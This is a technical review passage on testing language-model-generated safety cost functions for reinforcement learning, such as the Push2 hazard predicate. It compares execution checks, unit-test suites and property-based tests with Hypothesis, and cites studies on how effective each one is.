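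A check can also catch a fault without leading to its repair. Take the function from the first section that flagged every state because the documentation gave the radar formula the wrong way round. It would catch 100% of the violations and flag 100% of the safe samples, so the feedback would be that it is too conservative. The natural response is to lower its threshold from 0.10 to 0.05, which changes nothing, because empty radar sectors still read 0. A capable model might infer a deeper problem from the 100% figures, but the feedback doesn't mention one. If ten such versions failed in the same way, step 5 would still send one of them to training. An engineer could avoid this by stopping the run when no version passes and looking at the code.

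Testing successive versions on the same samples also raises the chance that a faulty one passes. If each version misses a different 2% of all violations, a single version has a 13% chance of passing a test with 100 samples ($0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$), but the chance that at least one of ten versions passes is about 76%. The true figure is probably lower because real revisions resemble each other more than this, but a score of 100 out of 100 is still weaker evidence after several attempts than it would be on fresh samples. Even one attempt on fresh samples leaves room for a true miss rate of up to about 3%. A second set of violations, used only once at the end, would give a fairer measurement, but Xue and colleagues don't report one.

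Despite these limits, comparing the code with recorded data can expose problems that a test written from the rule text does not, because the simulator supplied the labels. These problems include a wrong observation format, a missing quantity, and a rule text that disagrees with the cost the simulator assigns. The comparison exposed the Walker2d failures. Outside a simulator, it is difficult to get 100 labelled violations, and someone would have to decide which recorded states count as violations.

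### Syntax tests, manual review and short training runs

The earlier system of Wang and colleagues, from July 2024, first tests the generated code for syntax errors. A person then rejects any function that clearly conflicts with the task, such as one with a term that works against the safety requirement. The system uses no recorded violations.

A syntax test alone is a weak check in Python, because an undefined variable raises an error only when the line that uses it runs. In the truck experiments from the previous section, syntax errors caused only a minority of the crashes. The reviewer has to catch any errors the syntax test misses, and Wang and colleagues say little about how the review works. They don't report how many functions either step rejected or how many faulty ones got through, so the detection rate is unknown here too.

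The functions that remain go into short training runs. The system trains agents for a set number of rounds, stops early, and scores how they behave. It then combines the cost functions $f_1, \dots, f_n$ into a weighted sum

$$f^w = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i f_i$$

where $s_i$ is the normalised score that function $i$ earned. A bad function should get a small weight, but it stays in the sum unless its weight is zero. A term with a reversed comparison would still pull the agent the wrong way, only less strongly. For a yes-or-no predicate this kind of averaging isn't available at all, unless one turns it into a vote.

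Wang and colleagues tested the system on one navigation task with stationary hazards. Without a generated cost function, the agent entered a hazard in 22% of episodes. With the system and a late evaluation, it entered none, but training took 1.6 times as long. An early evaluation cut the extra time to 8%, but the agent then entered a hazard in 2.3% of episodes. These results show that short runs can lead to useful cost functions for this task, but they don't measure how often the scoring caught a faulty one.

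The language model also writes the function that scores the agents, and the choice of function affected the results. With a different generated scoring function and a late evaluation, the agent completed the task in 87% of episodes, compared with 100% before. A short training run therefore moves the oracle problem to the scoring function, which someone also has to check. Stopping early may also miss the kind of failure that Pan and colleagues saw only in more capable agents.

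### Judging a function by the planner's route

Seffo and colleagues' system generates functions to guide a path planner, not a learning agent, and has no step that rejects a bad function. The researchers tested the system by running it ten times in each of four scenarios. Both planning algorithms they tried gave the right result every time with the generated functions and failed every time without them.

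A run counted as a success if the planner found a valid path or correctly reported that none existed. Two of the scenarios, a security camera that the robot must not pass and the kitchen with an animal in it, had no valid path, so a function that forbade far too much would have passed both. The other two, a hidden hole and the hot fireplace, limit wrongful flags somewhat, because a function that blocked every route would fail them. But a function whose forbidden zone was merely too large could still pass, with the planner taking a longer detour.

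The fireplace prompt gives a heat intensity of 1,000, a dissipation factor of 0.5 and a maximum safe level of 50. It asks for a hemispherical model of the heat but gives no formula. If the heat falls off exponentially with the dissipation factor as its rate, it drops to the safe level 6.0 metres away. If it spreads evenly over a hemisphere and the factor is ignored, the distance is 1.8 metres. The prompt also lists a distance threshold of 0.5. These readings produce very different predicates, but a detour through another room might satisfy more than one of them.

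Judging a function by whether the planner succeeds can also reject a correct function. The planner samples points from the forbidden region beforehand and rejects any position too close to one of them, rather than calling the function on each position. With 1,000 points per rule this worked in all four scenarios, but with 100 points the planner produced invalid paths in the camera and fireplace scenarios. The points were too sparse to fill the region, so the robot could pass between them even if the function was correct.

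Seffo and colleagues compared six language models and found that each one worked either every time or never. The smallest, with 1 billion parameters, failed in every scenario. Ten runs per scenario is less evidence than it sounds, because if a model writes nearly the same function each time, ten successful runs mostly repeat one test. The experiment is then closer to testing four functions than forty. It does not provide a detection rate. The researchers point out that experts can read and correct the functions, but they did not test how well experts do this.

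A direct test would be simple to add. For the hole, one could check the function's answer at the hole's centre, just inside its edge, just outside it and far away. This would show where the function was wrong even if the planner happened to take a safe route.

### Execution tests in reward design

Reward code has received more attention than cost code, and the most common check is to run it. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes CARD, a system that briefly runs each new reward function to look for syntax errors and crashes. If the function fails, CARD discards it and asks the model again, up to ten times. It does not send back the error message, because the model might change the function's logic while trying to fix the crash. Revisions in PROCO could also introduce new faults, but PROCO repeats both of its tests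 on each version.

On average, 12% of CARD's functions failed to run, compared with 17% of Eureka's and 48% of Text2Reward's. These figures measure how often the model writes broken code, not what share of faulty functions the execution test catches. Sun and colleagues don't report how many functions with wrong logic passed the test.

An execution test finds a crash only if the test inputs trigger it. For example, a test with one ordinary state won't reveal a division by zero that happens when the robot stands exactly on a hazard's centre. PROCO's comparison with its full recordings is more likely to find such crashes because it runs the function on every recorded state.

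Code can run without errors and still be useless for training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes one round in which a model wrote eight reward functions for pressing a button with a robot arm. All eight passed the execution test, but the agents trained on them had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%. The range would probably be narrower for cost predicates, because a reward can be correct and still give the agent too little guidance.

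CARD therefore also checks whether a new reward function gives successful attempts a higher average reward per step than failed ones, using recorded attempts by earlier agents. If the share of successful attempts that rank correctly is below 0.8, the system requests a new function and skips training. The check can't run on the first function because there are no recorded attempts yet. Sun and colleagues show that agents do worse without this feedback, but again give no detection rate. Some other reward systems use a language model as a critic.

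One could use the same idea for a cost predicate by checking that unsafe episodes get a higher total cost than safe ones. This requires labeling only whole episodes, not individual states, so the data is easier to collect. But ranking is too weak a test for a cost with a limit. Suppose a faulty predicate adds 1 to the cost when the agent enters a hazard but adds nothing while it stays there. An episode with 60 steps inside one hazard gets a total cost of 1 and a safe episode gets 0, so the ranking is correct. With a limit of 25, the agent could stay in the hazard for the whole episode without exceeding the limit.

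## What do unit tests catch?

A unit test runs a function on one chosen input and compares the output with an answer that someone worked out beforehand. For a cost predicate, the input is a single state and the answer is 0 or 1. None of the papers in the previous section reports testing cost code this way, although the rule text supplies the answers and most tests take one line. The measurements of how much unit tests catch come from general software, but we can work out by hand what a small suite would catch for Push2.

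### A suite for Push2

A Push2 observation for the Point robot has 76 numbers, so it helps to have a function that builds one from distances:

```python
def state(hazard=3, pillar=3, box=3, sector=0):
    obs = [0.0] * 76
    for start, d in ((28, hazard), (44, pillar), (60, box)):
        obs[start + sector] = (3 - d) / 3
    return obs

assert get_cost(state(hazard=0.29)) == 1
assert get_cost(state(hazard=0.31)) == 0
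```

Each `assert` line is a test, and Python stops with an error if the comparison is false. The default distance of 3 metres puts an object out of range.

The remaining tests come from reading the rule text clause by clause. Each clause needs a state that clearly breaks it and one that clearly doesn't, and a clause with a number in it needs a state on each side of the boundary. For each clause, at least one state must break only that clause. The last column lists the mistakes from the second section that would make each test fail. The pillar tests assume that the robot and the pillar touch when their centres are 0.30 metres apart.

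| State | Expected | Mistakes that the test catches |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in range | 0 | Reversed comparison |
| Hazard at 0.10 m | 1 | Reversed comparison, wrong slice, "and" for "or" |
| Hazard at 0.29 m | 1 | The same three, and a threshold of 0.95 |
| Hazard at 0.31 m | 0 | Reversed comparison, distance used as a reading |
| Pillar at 0.30 m | 1 | Dropped clause, "and" for "or", a contact threshold of 1.0 |
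| Pillar at 1.00 m | 0 | Reversed comparison, a pillar zone that is far too wide |
| Hazard at 0.10 m and pillar at 0.30 m | 1 | Adding up the clauses and returning 2 |
| Box at 0.20 m | 0 | Reversed comparison, wrong slice |
| 40 numbers instead of 76 | Error | No check on the length |

Code that doesn't run fails every test. The first two tests alone, one on a safe state and one on an unsafe state, would catch four of the nine kinds of mistake in the second section. The whole suite catches eight, but this score overstates how good the suite is, because anyone who has the list of mistakes can write a test for each.

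A unit test that calls the predicate only once misses a wrong time scope, where the predicate returns 1 when the robot enters a hazard but not while it stays there. To catch this, the test has to call the predicate twice in a row with the robot inside the hazard and check that it returns 1 both times.

A test's input matters as much as its expected answer. The helper puts every object in the same radar sector unless told otherwise, so the suite misses the blind sector described in the second section. Running the hazard tests in all 16 sectors would catch it. In the contact test, a tester might wrongly assume that touching means a distance of zero and enter a reading of 1.0, which would let the faulty contact threshold pass. Xue and colleagues warn the model about this mistake in their prompt, and a tester needs the same warning or, better, a recorded observation of a real collision.

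The shortened predicate from the first section fails the last test in the table. When it gets 40 numbers, Python cuts the hazard slice to eight values without raising an error. The full version that Xue and colleagues print passes because it raises an error for anything shorter than 48 values. But it can still accept an observation from the wrong task. According to Safety-Gymnasium's documentation, Push0, an easier version of the task, has only 32 radar readings, for the goal and the box. With a robot that adds 24 sensor values of its own, the observation has 56 numbers. The function would accept it and read motion sensors as hazards and the goal as a pillar.

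### When the rule text has no answer

A test needs an expected output, and sometimes the rule text doesn't determine it. For example, many people would say that a hazard at exactly 0.30 metres is "within 0.3 metres", and the model's code counts it as such because it uses `>=`, but "within" can also mean strictly inside. The choice hardly matters here, because a moving robot is almost never exactly 0.30 metres from a hazard. A test at that distance would mostly check how the computer rounds, so 0.29 and 0.31 are better inputs.

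The pillar clause has a bigger gap because it doesn't define "contact". For the robot in the first section that passes 0.42 metres from a pillar, the expected result could be 0 or 1, depending on the definition. The model's first function returns 1, but that doesn't make 1 the right value for the test. Only the rule's author can decide, and they should be asked before an agent trains on the model's guess.

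Deliberate margins raise the same question. PROCO's final predicate, which uses a hazard zone of 0.45 metres, fails only one test in the table, the one with a hazard at 0.31 metres. If the designers want the margin, the expected answer for that test should be 1. A suite could instead leave distances between 0.30 and 0.45 metres untested, but it would then also accept an accidental margin.

### Testers with and without the specification

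The best evidence on what makes unit tests effective comes from a controlled experiment on small Python functions. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) reports the experiment, which examined whether tests written by a language model help because there are many of them or because they draw on a specification.

For each task, a model wrote a function from a short request that left out some edge cases. The researchers planted no bugs. Another model, always Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the main experiment, then wrote a fixed number of tests without seeing the code. In one condition it got the same short request and an instruction to cover invalid inputs and edge cases. In the other it also got the specification, split into about five rules per task, and wrote one test per rule. A repair step used the failing tests to fix the code. The researchers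 then evaluated the result with a hand-written test suite that covered more than the rules and that none of the models had seen.

One task was to write `clamp(x, lo, hi)`, which forces a number into a range. The specification requires an error if the lower limit is above the upper one, but the models tended to write `max(lo, min(x, hi))`, which returns a number instead. Tests written from the specification caught this in all 6 faulty drafts, compared with 2 of 6 for tests written without it.

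Across eight such tasks, the code was correct after repair 62% of the time without the specification and 100% of the time with it. This gain of 38 percentage points was the same for code from a small, a medium and a large Claude model. To find out where it came from, Haeri and Ghelichi varied what the tester received and counted how many of 30 faulty drafts its tests caught:

| What the tester received | Faulty drafts caught |
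|---|---|
| The request only | 0 |
| The request, with twice as many tests | 3 |
| The request, and an instruction to plan the cases first | 2 |
| The request, and an instruction to test edge cases | 18 |
| The request and the specification as a paragraph | 27 |
| The request and the specification as a checklist | 30 |

So most of the gain came from the content of the specification, and the checklist format added a little. The three misses with the paragraph version were all on one task, where the tester had the rule but didn't write a test that triggered the bug. The same thing happened once with a checklist. On a separate task, the rule required a size of at least 1, and the tester tried 0, which the code rejected, but not −1, which it accepted.

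The specification also reduced false alarms, where a test rejects correct code. (A wrongful flag is an error of the predicate itself.) On three tasks with trickier rules, tests written without the specification rejected correct code in 33% of checks, compared with 0% for tests written from it. One of the functions turned column numbers into spreadsheet letters, and its specification covered only positive numbers. The tester tried 0 and assumed it should raise an error, but the reference program returns an empty string. *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (2026) describes similar guesswork in a small sample of tests written by two older models that had too little context.

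A false alarm does more harm if a model repairs the code automatically. In another task, the tester's expected output was "1h 0m 0s", but the specification required "1h", and the repair step changed the code to match the test.

Haeri and Ghelichi added six tasks whose edge cases come from published standards and common conventions, such as the format of internet addresses and the check digit in book numbers. This addresses the concern that they chose edge cases that suited their method. The gap was larger on these tasks, where tests written with the rules caught 100% of faults and tests written without them caught 32%. Eight test suites written without the rules caught only 52% when combined, and adding the second suite accounted for all of the gain.

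The size of the gain is less certain than these figures suggest. When Haeri and Ghelichi reran the eight main tasks through a different service, the same Sonnet model caught all 30 faulty drafts without the specification, up from 18 in the original run. Across six tester models in that rerun, detection ranged from 50% to 100% without the specification and from 93% to 100% with it. The direction of the gain was more consistent. In a pooled comparison of 36 further tasks, detection was higher with the specification on 14 and tied on the other 22.

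Writing tests from a list of rules brought no gain on algorithmic problems. On eight tasks whose difficulty was in the logic, the models made no mistakes in 45 valid attempts, so there were no faults for the tests to catch. On 24 problems from HumanEval, a public benchmark with fairly complete problem descriptions, 22 of 360 programs were faulty. Tests written from the list caught 13 of them, and tests written without it caught 14.

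### Tests that copy the code's mistakes

Haeri and Ghelichi also tried showing the code to the tester. Detection fell from 7 of 24 faulty drafts to none when the tester lacked the specification, but stayed at 24 of 24 when the tester had it.

To fill in an expected output, a tester looks for evidence of what the program should do, and the code is often the most detailed evidence available. If the code is wrong, the tester mistakes the bug for intended behavior. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) gives an example in which a model rejected a correct test, saying the method "is expected to return -2", which was the value the faulty code returned.

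Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, studied how seeing incorrect code affects the tests that 11 language models write. On HumanEval, the models received a task description with either a correct or an incorrect program. When the program was correct, 80% of their tests were right, and the tests caught 87% of a set of known bugs. When it was incorrect, these figures fell to 57% and 75%. On code from real projects, the bug detection rate was much lower, at 13.5% with correct code and 7.1% with incorrect code.

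On HumanEval, the faulty code still made the tests worse even though the prompt included the description. This seems to conflict with the 24 out of 24 that Haeri and Ghelichi found. Their tester was a newer model, and it had to write one test for each explicit rule, so every expected output was based on a rule. Either difference could explain the result. For a cost predicate, the safe choice is to keep the code out of the tester's prompt, since the tester needs only the rule text and the observation description.

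Many test generators keep a test only if the current code passes it. This helps detect later changes to code that already works, but if the code is faulty, it discards the tests that reveal the fault. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, researchers put faults into 145 past changes to three large Python projects and had models write tests for the resulting code. Between 8% and 17% of the tests required the faulty behaviour, so they would fail once someone fixed the fault. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault, and a generator that kept only passing tests would have discarded these. The researchers chose faults that the projects' own tests missed, so the detection rates may be lower than for ordinary bugs.

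For Push2, for example, the test from the first section expects 0 for a hazard at 0.24 metres because the faulty threshold is 0.95. When an engineer later corrects the threshold to 0.90, the test fails, and the correction appears to have broken something.

### Do the results carry over to cost rules?

In Haeri and Ghelichi's main experiment, the tester had information that the programmer lacked. In PROCO, the model that writes the predicate has the full rule text, so a tester working from the same text adds a second reading but no new facts. The HumanEval result is probably the closer comparison, because that programmer also had a fairly complete description. In that experiment, the tests caught about 60% of the faults whether or not the tester had a list of rules. Expecting a gain of 38 points for cost code would therefore be a mistake.

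Expected outputs are easier to write for Push2 than for a complicated program, because the tester only has to compare a distance with 0.3 and convert it to a radar reading. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out in *HarnessLLM* that a tester who writes expected outputs has to solve the problem itself, which is hard when the program is complicated. When they asked Qwen3-32B for such tests, between 5% and 22% of its responses were invalid, depending on the benchmark.

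Rules about sequences of events, such as the cost rule "do not enter the same hazard twice within a minute", are harder to test. In Haeri and Ghelichi's multi-step tasks, the share of tests with a correct expected output fell to 87%, even with the specification.

The main obstacle is that cost rules are short but often vague. Haeri and Ghelichi tested what happens when a model has to work out the missing rules. When Sonnet derived rules from the short request alone, the resulting tests caught only 47% of the faults. When the prompt asked for error and boundary conditions, the tests caught every fault, but false alarms rose from 0% to 33% because Sonnet invented some of the new rules. For example, one rule rejected lowercase Roman numerals, which the specification allowed.

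A model that has to complete the Push2 rule would face the same problem. It could easily list "the robot is very close to a pillar" as an edge case, but it would have to guess the distance, like the 0.45 metres in the first predicate. People had to add or correct only five of the 38 rules for the eight tasks. This is little work, but the person doing it has to know the right answer.

The tester also needs every clause of the specification. When Haeri and Ghelichi removed the rules about invalid input, the number of faulty drafts detected dropped from 30 to 6. A clause can also go missing unnoticed if the code and the tests both depend on the same earlier step. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) describes a system that turns written access rules ("only managers may open this file") into code and tests it on requests it should allow and requests it should refuse. This is close to testing a cost predicate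 on safe and unsafe states. But the system first breaks each rule into components and builds the tests from those. If this step lost a condition, the code and the tests would probably both lack it. A tester who works from the original sentence avoids this problem.

Conditional rules need extra tests. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) presents a benchmark that turns 823 written rules for software projects into checking functions. Each function first checks whether the rule applies, then whether the code obeys it. According to the paper, violations are missed if the first check is too narrow. The kitchen rule from the first section is also conditional, since it applies only while an animal is inside. Its test suite should cover all four combinations of robot in or out and animal in or out. If the code recognised only dogs as animals, those four tests would miss the fault unless one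 of them used a cat.

### What does a pass mean?

Developers of code-writing models have a model write many programs, reject some of them with generated unit tests, and use the rest as training data. Work from 2025 shows two ways this filtering goes wrong, and both matter for a cost predicate that has to pass a test suite before agent training.

A strict filter rejects good programs. Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programs that had passed one, two, three or four generated tests. Requiring two tests instead of one improved the trained model by 3 points, but requiring more made it worse. The stricter filters mostly removed programs for hard problems, partly because the tests themselves contained errors. Improving the tests helped more than adding tests, and using tests aimed at edge cases and poorly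 covered logic improved the trained model by 3 points over using basic tests.

If each test independently has a 5% chance of having a wrong expected answer, a correct predicate has only a 63% chance of passing all nine tests in the Push2 suite.

Gureja and colleagues got better results by accepting programs that passed most of the tests, provided the tests were good. This policy is reasonable for tens of thousands of training examples, where a few bad ones do little harm, but it would work poorly for a single cost predicate. A function that fails only the test with a pillar at 0.30 metres passes eight of nine tests, yet it may have no pillar clause. With so few tests, someone can look at each failure and decide whether the code or the test is wrong.

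Weak tests create the opposite problem by accepting bad programs. He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, report that 60% of the programs that pass the tests in APPS, a widely used collection of programming problems, are wrong. How often an accepted program is correct also depends on which model wrote it. With one set of existing tests, 88% of the accepted programs from GPT-4o were correct, compared with 61% of those from a much smaller model.

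He et al. also used tests as the reward in reinforcement learning. A small model solved 38.5% of 105 problems before training, 37.0% after training with the existing tests and 39.4% after training with the improved tests. These differences are small for so few problems. With ten attempts per problem, the gap between the two trained models was wider, at 57% with the existing tests and 65% with the improved ones.

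A bad predicate can also pass the Push2 suite. Suppose the model uses `obs[-64:-32]` for the hazard readings, a slice that also includes the goal's radar. The function flags the robot whenever it comes within 0.3 metres of the goal. It still passes every test in the table, in every sector, because none of the tests puts the goal in range. One more test would catch the fault, but the tester would have to think of the goal, which isn't in the rule text.

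## What do property-based tests add?

The last faulty predicate in the previous section passed every unit test because no test put the goal in range. A property-based test depends less on which cases the tester thinks of. The tester states a general property that the predicate should have, such as "only hazards and pillars affect the cost", and a library searches many generated states for a counterexample.

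### Properties, generators and shrinking

Claessen and Hughes (2000) popularized the method with QuickCheck, a small tool for the programming language Haskell. One of their examples tests a function that reverses a list. Joining two lists and reversing the result should give the same list as reversing each one and joining them in the opposite order. The tester writes this property as a one-line function that returns true or false, and QuickCheck runs it on 100 random inputs. When the tester wrote the property with the wrong order, QuickCheck found a counterexample, the lists [2] and [-2, 1], after one test.

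A pass can be almost worthless if the test inputs come from a poor generator. In another example, Claessen and Hughes tested a function that inserts a number into a sorted list. The tool generated random lists and threw away the unsorted ones. Short lists are more likely to be sorted by chance, so in one run only 19 of the 100 remaining lists had more than one element. A function that fails on longer lists could easily have passed. Claessen and Hughes solved this with a generator that produces sorted lists directly.

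A random counterexample often contains irrelevant detail. Modern libraries therefore shrink it by repeatedly simplifying the failing input and keeping each simpler version that still fails. Hypothesis, the standard property-based testing library for Python, does this automatically. For Push2, it might first find a failure with three hazards and two pillars at irregular distances, then reduce it to one hazard at a round distance.

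### Four properties for Push2

The generator below places up to three hazards, up to three pillars, a goal and a box. Each has a radar sector and a distance, which the code converts to a reading. Push2 has four hazards, but those out of range read 0, so a state with fewer is valid. (A real object can raise several neighbouring readings, which this version ignores.)

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

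spot = st.tuples(st.integers(0, 15), st.floats(0, 3))   # sector, metres
some = st.lists(spot, max_size=3)
one = st.lists(spot, max_size=1)

def radar(objects):
    r = [0.0] * 16
    for sector, d in objects:
        r[sector] = max(r[sector], (3 - d) / 3)
    return r

def cost(hazards, pillars, goal, box):
    return get_cost([0.0] * 12 + radar(goal) + radar(hazards)
                    + radar(pillars) + radar(box))
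```

Each test compares the predicate's output on two related states. The letters `h`, `p`, `g` and `b` stand for hazards, pillars, goal and box.

```python
@given(some, some, one, one, spot, st.floats(0, 1))
def test_closer_hazard(h, p, g, b, new, k):
    sector, d = new
    assert cost(h + [(sector, d * k)], p, g, b) >= cost(h + [new], p, g, b)

@given(some, some, one, one, st.integers(1, 15))
def test_rotation(h, p, g, b, n):
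    turned = [[((s + n) % 16, d) for s, d in objects]
              for objects in (h, p, g, b)]
    assert cost(*turned) == cost(h, p, g, b)

@given(some, some, one, one, one, one)
def test_goal_and_box(h, p, g, b, g2, b2):
    assert cost(h, p, g2, b2) == cost(h, p, g, b)

@given(some, some, one, one, spot)
def test_extra_hazard(h, p, g, b, new):
    assert cost(h + [new], p, g, b) >= cost(h, p, g, b)
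```

| Property | Mistakes it exposes | Wrong predicates that still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a hazard closer never turns 1 into 0 | Reversed comparison | One that ignores hazards |
| Rotating all the radars together changes nothing | A blind sector; charging only for entering a hazard | One with a reversed comparison |
| Moving the box or the goal changes nothing | Using the box's or the goal's readings as hazard readings | One without a pillar clause |
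| Adding a hazard never makes a state safe | Reversed comparison; averaging the hazard readings instead of taking the largest | One with a blind sector |

The rotation test catches the entry-only fault because it calls the predicate twice with the robot equally close to a hazard. The first call returns 1 and the second returns 0.

The third test catches the goal fault from the previous section because the tester varied every radar reading that the rule text doesn't mention. If the test changed only the box readings, it would miss the fault. The tester could also vary the 12 motion-sensor values.

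A predicate that always returns 1 or always returns 0 passes all four tests. For example, the predicate in the first section that copied the reversed radar formula from the documentation returns 1 on every state the robot can reach. A single unit test with nothing in range is enough to rule it out.

The four properties also miss wrong thresholds, a distance used as a reading, a dropped pillar clause, "and" in place of "or", and a contact threshold that the radar can never reach. They catch only four of the nine kinds of mistake in the second section, while the unit tests catch eight. But the properties catch the one kind that the unit tests miss, the wrong time scope, as well as the blind sector and the goal fault. Running the properties and the unit tests together covers all nine kinds of mistake.

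### The generator decides what a pass is worth

A simpler generator would fill the observation with random numbers between 0 and 1. With 16 hazard readings and 16 pillar readings, at least one reading almost always exceeds its threshold, so only 1.4% of the states are safe. The predicate returns 1 on an unsafe state wherever the goal is, so the third test can't expose the goal fault on those states. If each number is equally likely, 100 random cases would have only about a 34% chance of catching the fault.

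If the generator above drew states evenly, about 68% of them would be safe, and 100 cases would catch the fault more than 99% of the time. The rotation test is less likely to catch the blind sector, because it needs a state in which only one hazard breaks the rule and the rotation moves that hazard into or out of the sector. It would succeed about 73% of the time with 100 cases and almost always with 1,000. Hypothesis doesn't draw evenly, so these figures are rough. Each call to the predicate takes a tiny fraction of a second, so there is little reason to stop at 100 cases.

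After a failure, shrinking would reduce the blind-sector counterexample to something like a single hazard at distance 0 that is assigned a cost of 1 in sector 0 and 0 in sector 15. An engineer who sees this would probably check the end of the slice first.

### Checking without the right answer

None of the four tests needs to know whether a state is safe. *Gimitest* (2026), a tool for testing trained agents, uses the standard name for such a rule, a metamorphic relation, and defines it as

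$$r_i(x, y) \Rightarrow r_o(P(x), P(y))$$

If two inputs $x$ and $y$ are related by $r_i$, then the program's outputs on them must be related by $r_o$. In the first test, $y$ is the state $x$ with one hazard moved closer, and the output relation is $P(y) \ge P(x)$. A correct program must satisfy the relation, but an incorrect program can satisfy it too, so the relation is only a partial oracle.

Property-based tests help most where the rule text is vague. Nobody can write a unit test for a robot 0.42 metres from a pillar until the author defines "very close", but whatever the definition, moving a pillar closer should never change the predicate's output from 1 to 0. Deliberate margins don't cause failures either. PROCO's final predicate, which has a 0.45-metre hazard zone, passes all four tests. Testers can also apply the relations to unlabelled recorded observations, for example by rotating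 each block of 16 readings. These inputs have the simulator's real format, so they can't repeat a mistake in the documentation.

The closest measurement of what relations can catch comes from another kind of generated code. In *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, Li and Hai (2026) tested programs that turn a written planning problem into equations for a solver. Their tests change a quantity in the problem, solve it again and check how the solution changes. For example, a larger budget must never make the best plan worse. The tests rejected none of the correct programs, including 326 reference models, and caught 56.1% of the core errors.

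They also proved that no test that changes a single quantity can reveal a number that is wrong by a constant factor. The wrong thresholds in Push2 are a similar problem. Both 0.95 and 0.90 give a hazard zone that behaves sensibly as hazards move, and only the number in the rule text shows which is right.

A property can use that number directly:

```python
@given(some, some, one, one, st.integers(0, 15), st.floats(0, 0.29))
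def test_hazard_zone(h, p, g, b, sector, d):
    assert cost(h + [(sector, d)], p, g, b) == 1
```

This test catches the threshold of 0.95, the "and" used in place of "or", and the blind sector. It also rejects a predicate that always returns 0. A matching test for safe states would reject one that always returns 1, but whoever writes that test has to know how much margin the designers want.

### A false property rejects correct code

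A property-based test can fail because the property itself is wrong. For Walker2d, the walking robot with a speed limit, a tester might write the property "increasing the velocity never turns 1 into 0". The function that PROCO generated uses the absolute value of velocity, so that running backwards too fast also counts. It correctly turns 1 into 0 when the velocity increases from −3 to −1, and the test fails. The property should have used speed instead of velocity.

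Rotation invariance also depends on the rule. It holds for this one but would not for a rule such as "do not drive towards a hazard", where the direction matters.

Li and Hai compared their tests with an earlier method that makes an extreme change to a quantity and flags the program if the result moves by less than 5%. It is plausible but wrong to expect the result always to move, because a limit that has no effect on the best plan can change without affecting the result. The method therefore flagged 54.9% of the correct programs. An equivalent test for Push2 would expect the predicate's output to change from 1 to 0 when the nearest hazard is removed. A correct predicate would fail that test whenever a second hazard or a pillar is also too close.

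Even sound relations can produce false alarms if a model misreads the text they depend on. In Li and Hai's tests on newly generated programs, a language model extracted each number's role from the problem description. Among flagged programs that still reached the right final value, only 23.2% of the flags came from real defects in the program, and extraction errors accounted for much of the rest.

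Like wrong unit tests, false properties do more harm when a model repairs the code automatically. *Effective LLM-Driven Code Generation with Pythoness* (Levin, Gwilt and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a developer can state properties in plain English, such as "output of f is always even", and the system regenerates the function until it passes. Given the false Walker2d property, such a loop could remove the absolute value and let the robot run backwards at any speed. The paper's worked example uses only unit tests, so it provides no evidence on how well the properties work.

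### Can language models write useful properties?

Published work on generating cost code doesn't report using property-based tests, so the evidence comes from general software. It suggests that models write useful properties, but someone needs to check the failures.

Haeri and Ghelichi included a property-based tester in their experiment on small Python functions. It had only the short request, not the specification, yet it caught 28 of the 30 faulty drafts, compared with 18 for the edge-case tests in the previous section. Random inputs thus made up for most of the missing specification in detecting faults, but they did not prevent false alarms. Two of the 15 sets of properties rejected the correct reference program because they required an error for the Roman numeral "IIII". The specification prohibited only invalid characters, so the model had added this requirement.

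Property-based tests did no better than ordinary ones in a direct comparison. *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) had Claude 4 Sonnet write both kinds of test for 16 HumanEval problems whose standard solutions have bugs in edge cases.

| Tests that found the bug | Problems out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Both kinds | 9 |
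| Property-based tests only | 2 |
| Example-based tests only | 2 |
| Neither | 3 |

Property-based and example-based tests each caught 11 bugs, and together they caught 13. The sample is small, but individual cases show why each kind missed bugs. One function was too slow for large inputs. The property-based tests exposed this because they went up to 100, while the examples stopped at 35. Another function gave wrong answers for zero and negative numbers. The examples included several of these, but every property-based generator started at 1. Similarly, a Push2 generator that only placed hazards beyond 0.5 metres would miss any bug that appears only at closer distances, however many cases it generated.

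The researchers removed faulty tests by hand before scoring, discarding 7 of 146 property-based tests (5%) and 48 of 468 examples (10%). A property doesn't need an exact expected output, which may explain why a smaller share of properties was faulty. But each property covers many inputs, so a false one can reject correct code in nearly every run.

Models may also need to be asked explicitly for property-based tests. In *PBT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents write these tests, the agents never used Hypothesis when the instructions only asked them to find untested behaviour and write a failing test.

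### How many reported failures are real bugs?

*Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, that searched 100 popular Python packages for bugs. The agent read the code and its documentation, wrote properties, tested them and examined each failure before reporting it. Its instructions limited it to properties explicitly claimed for the code. One property was that a probability distribution in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, never produces negative numbers. The test showed that it sometimes did, and the maintainers accepted a fix.

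The agent filed 984 reports for about $5.60 each. After removing the lowest-scoring fifth, the researchers reviewed a random sample of 50. They judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% worth reporting to the maintainers. Of the 21 reports that a model had given the top score, 18 were valid. Some of the false alarms came from reasonable guesses about what the developers intended. For example, one report was based on the assumption that a function for the date of Easter should return a Sunday. The function returned other days for one calendar, and the maintainers explained that this was intended.

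*A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) ran nearly the same agent with the newer Claude Opus 5 on ten large programs, including databases and compilers. Of the 180 bug reports filed, developers confirmed 65 as new bugs and rejected 3. Another 44 described real bugs that others had already reported, and 68 were still awaiting a response.

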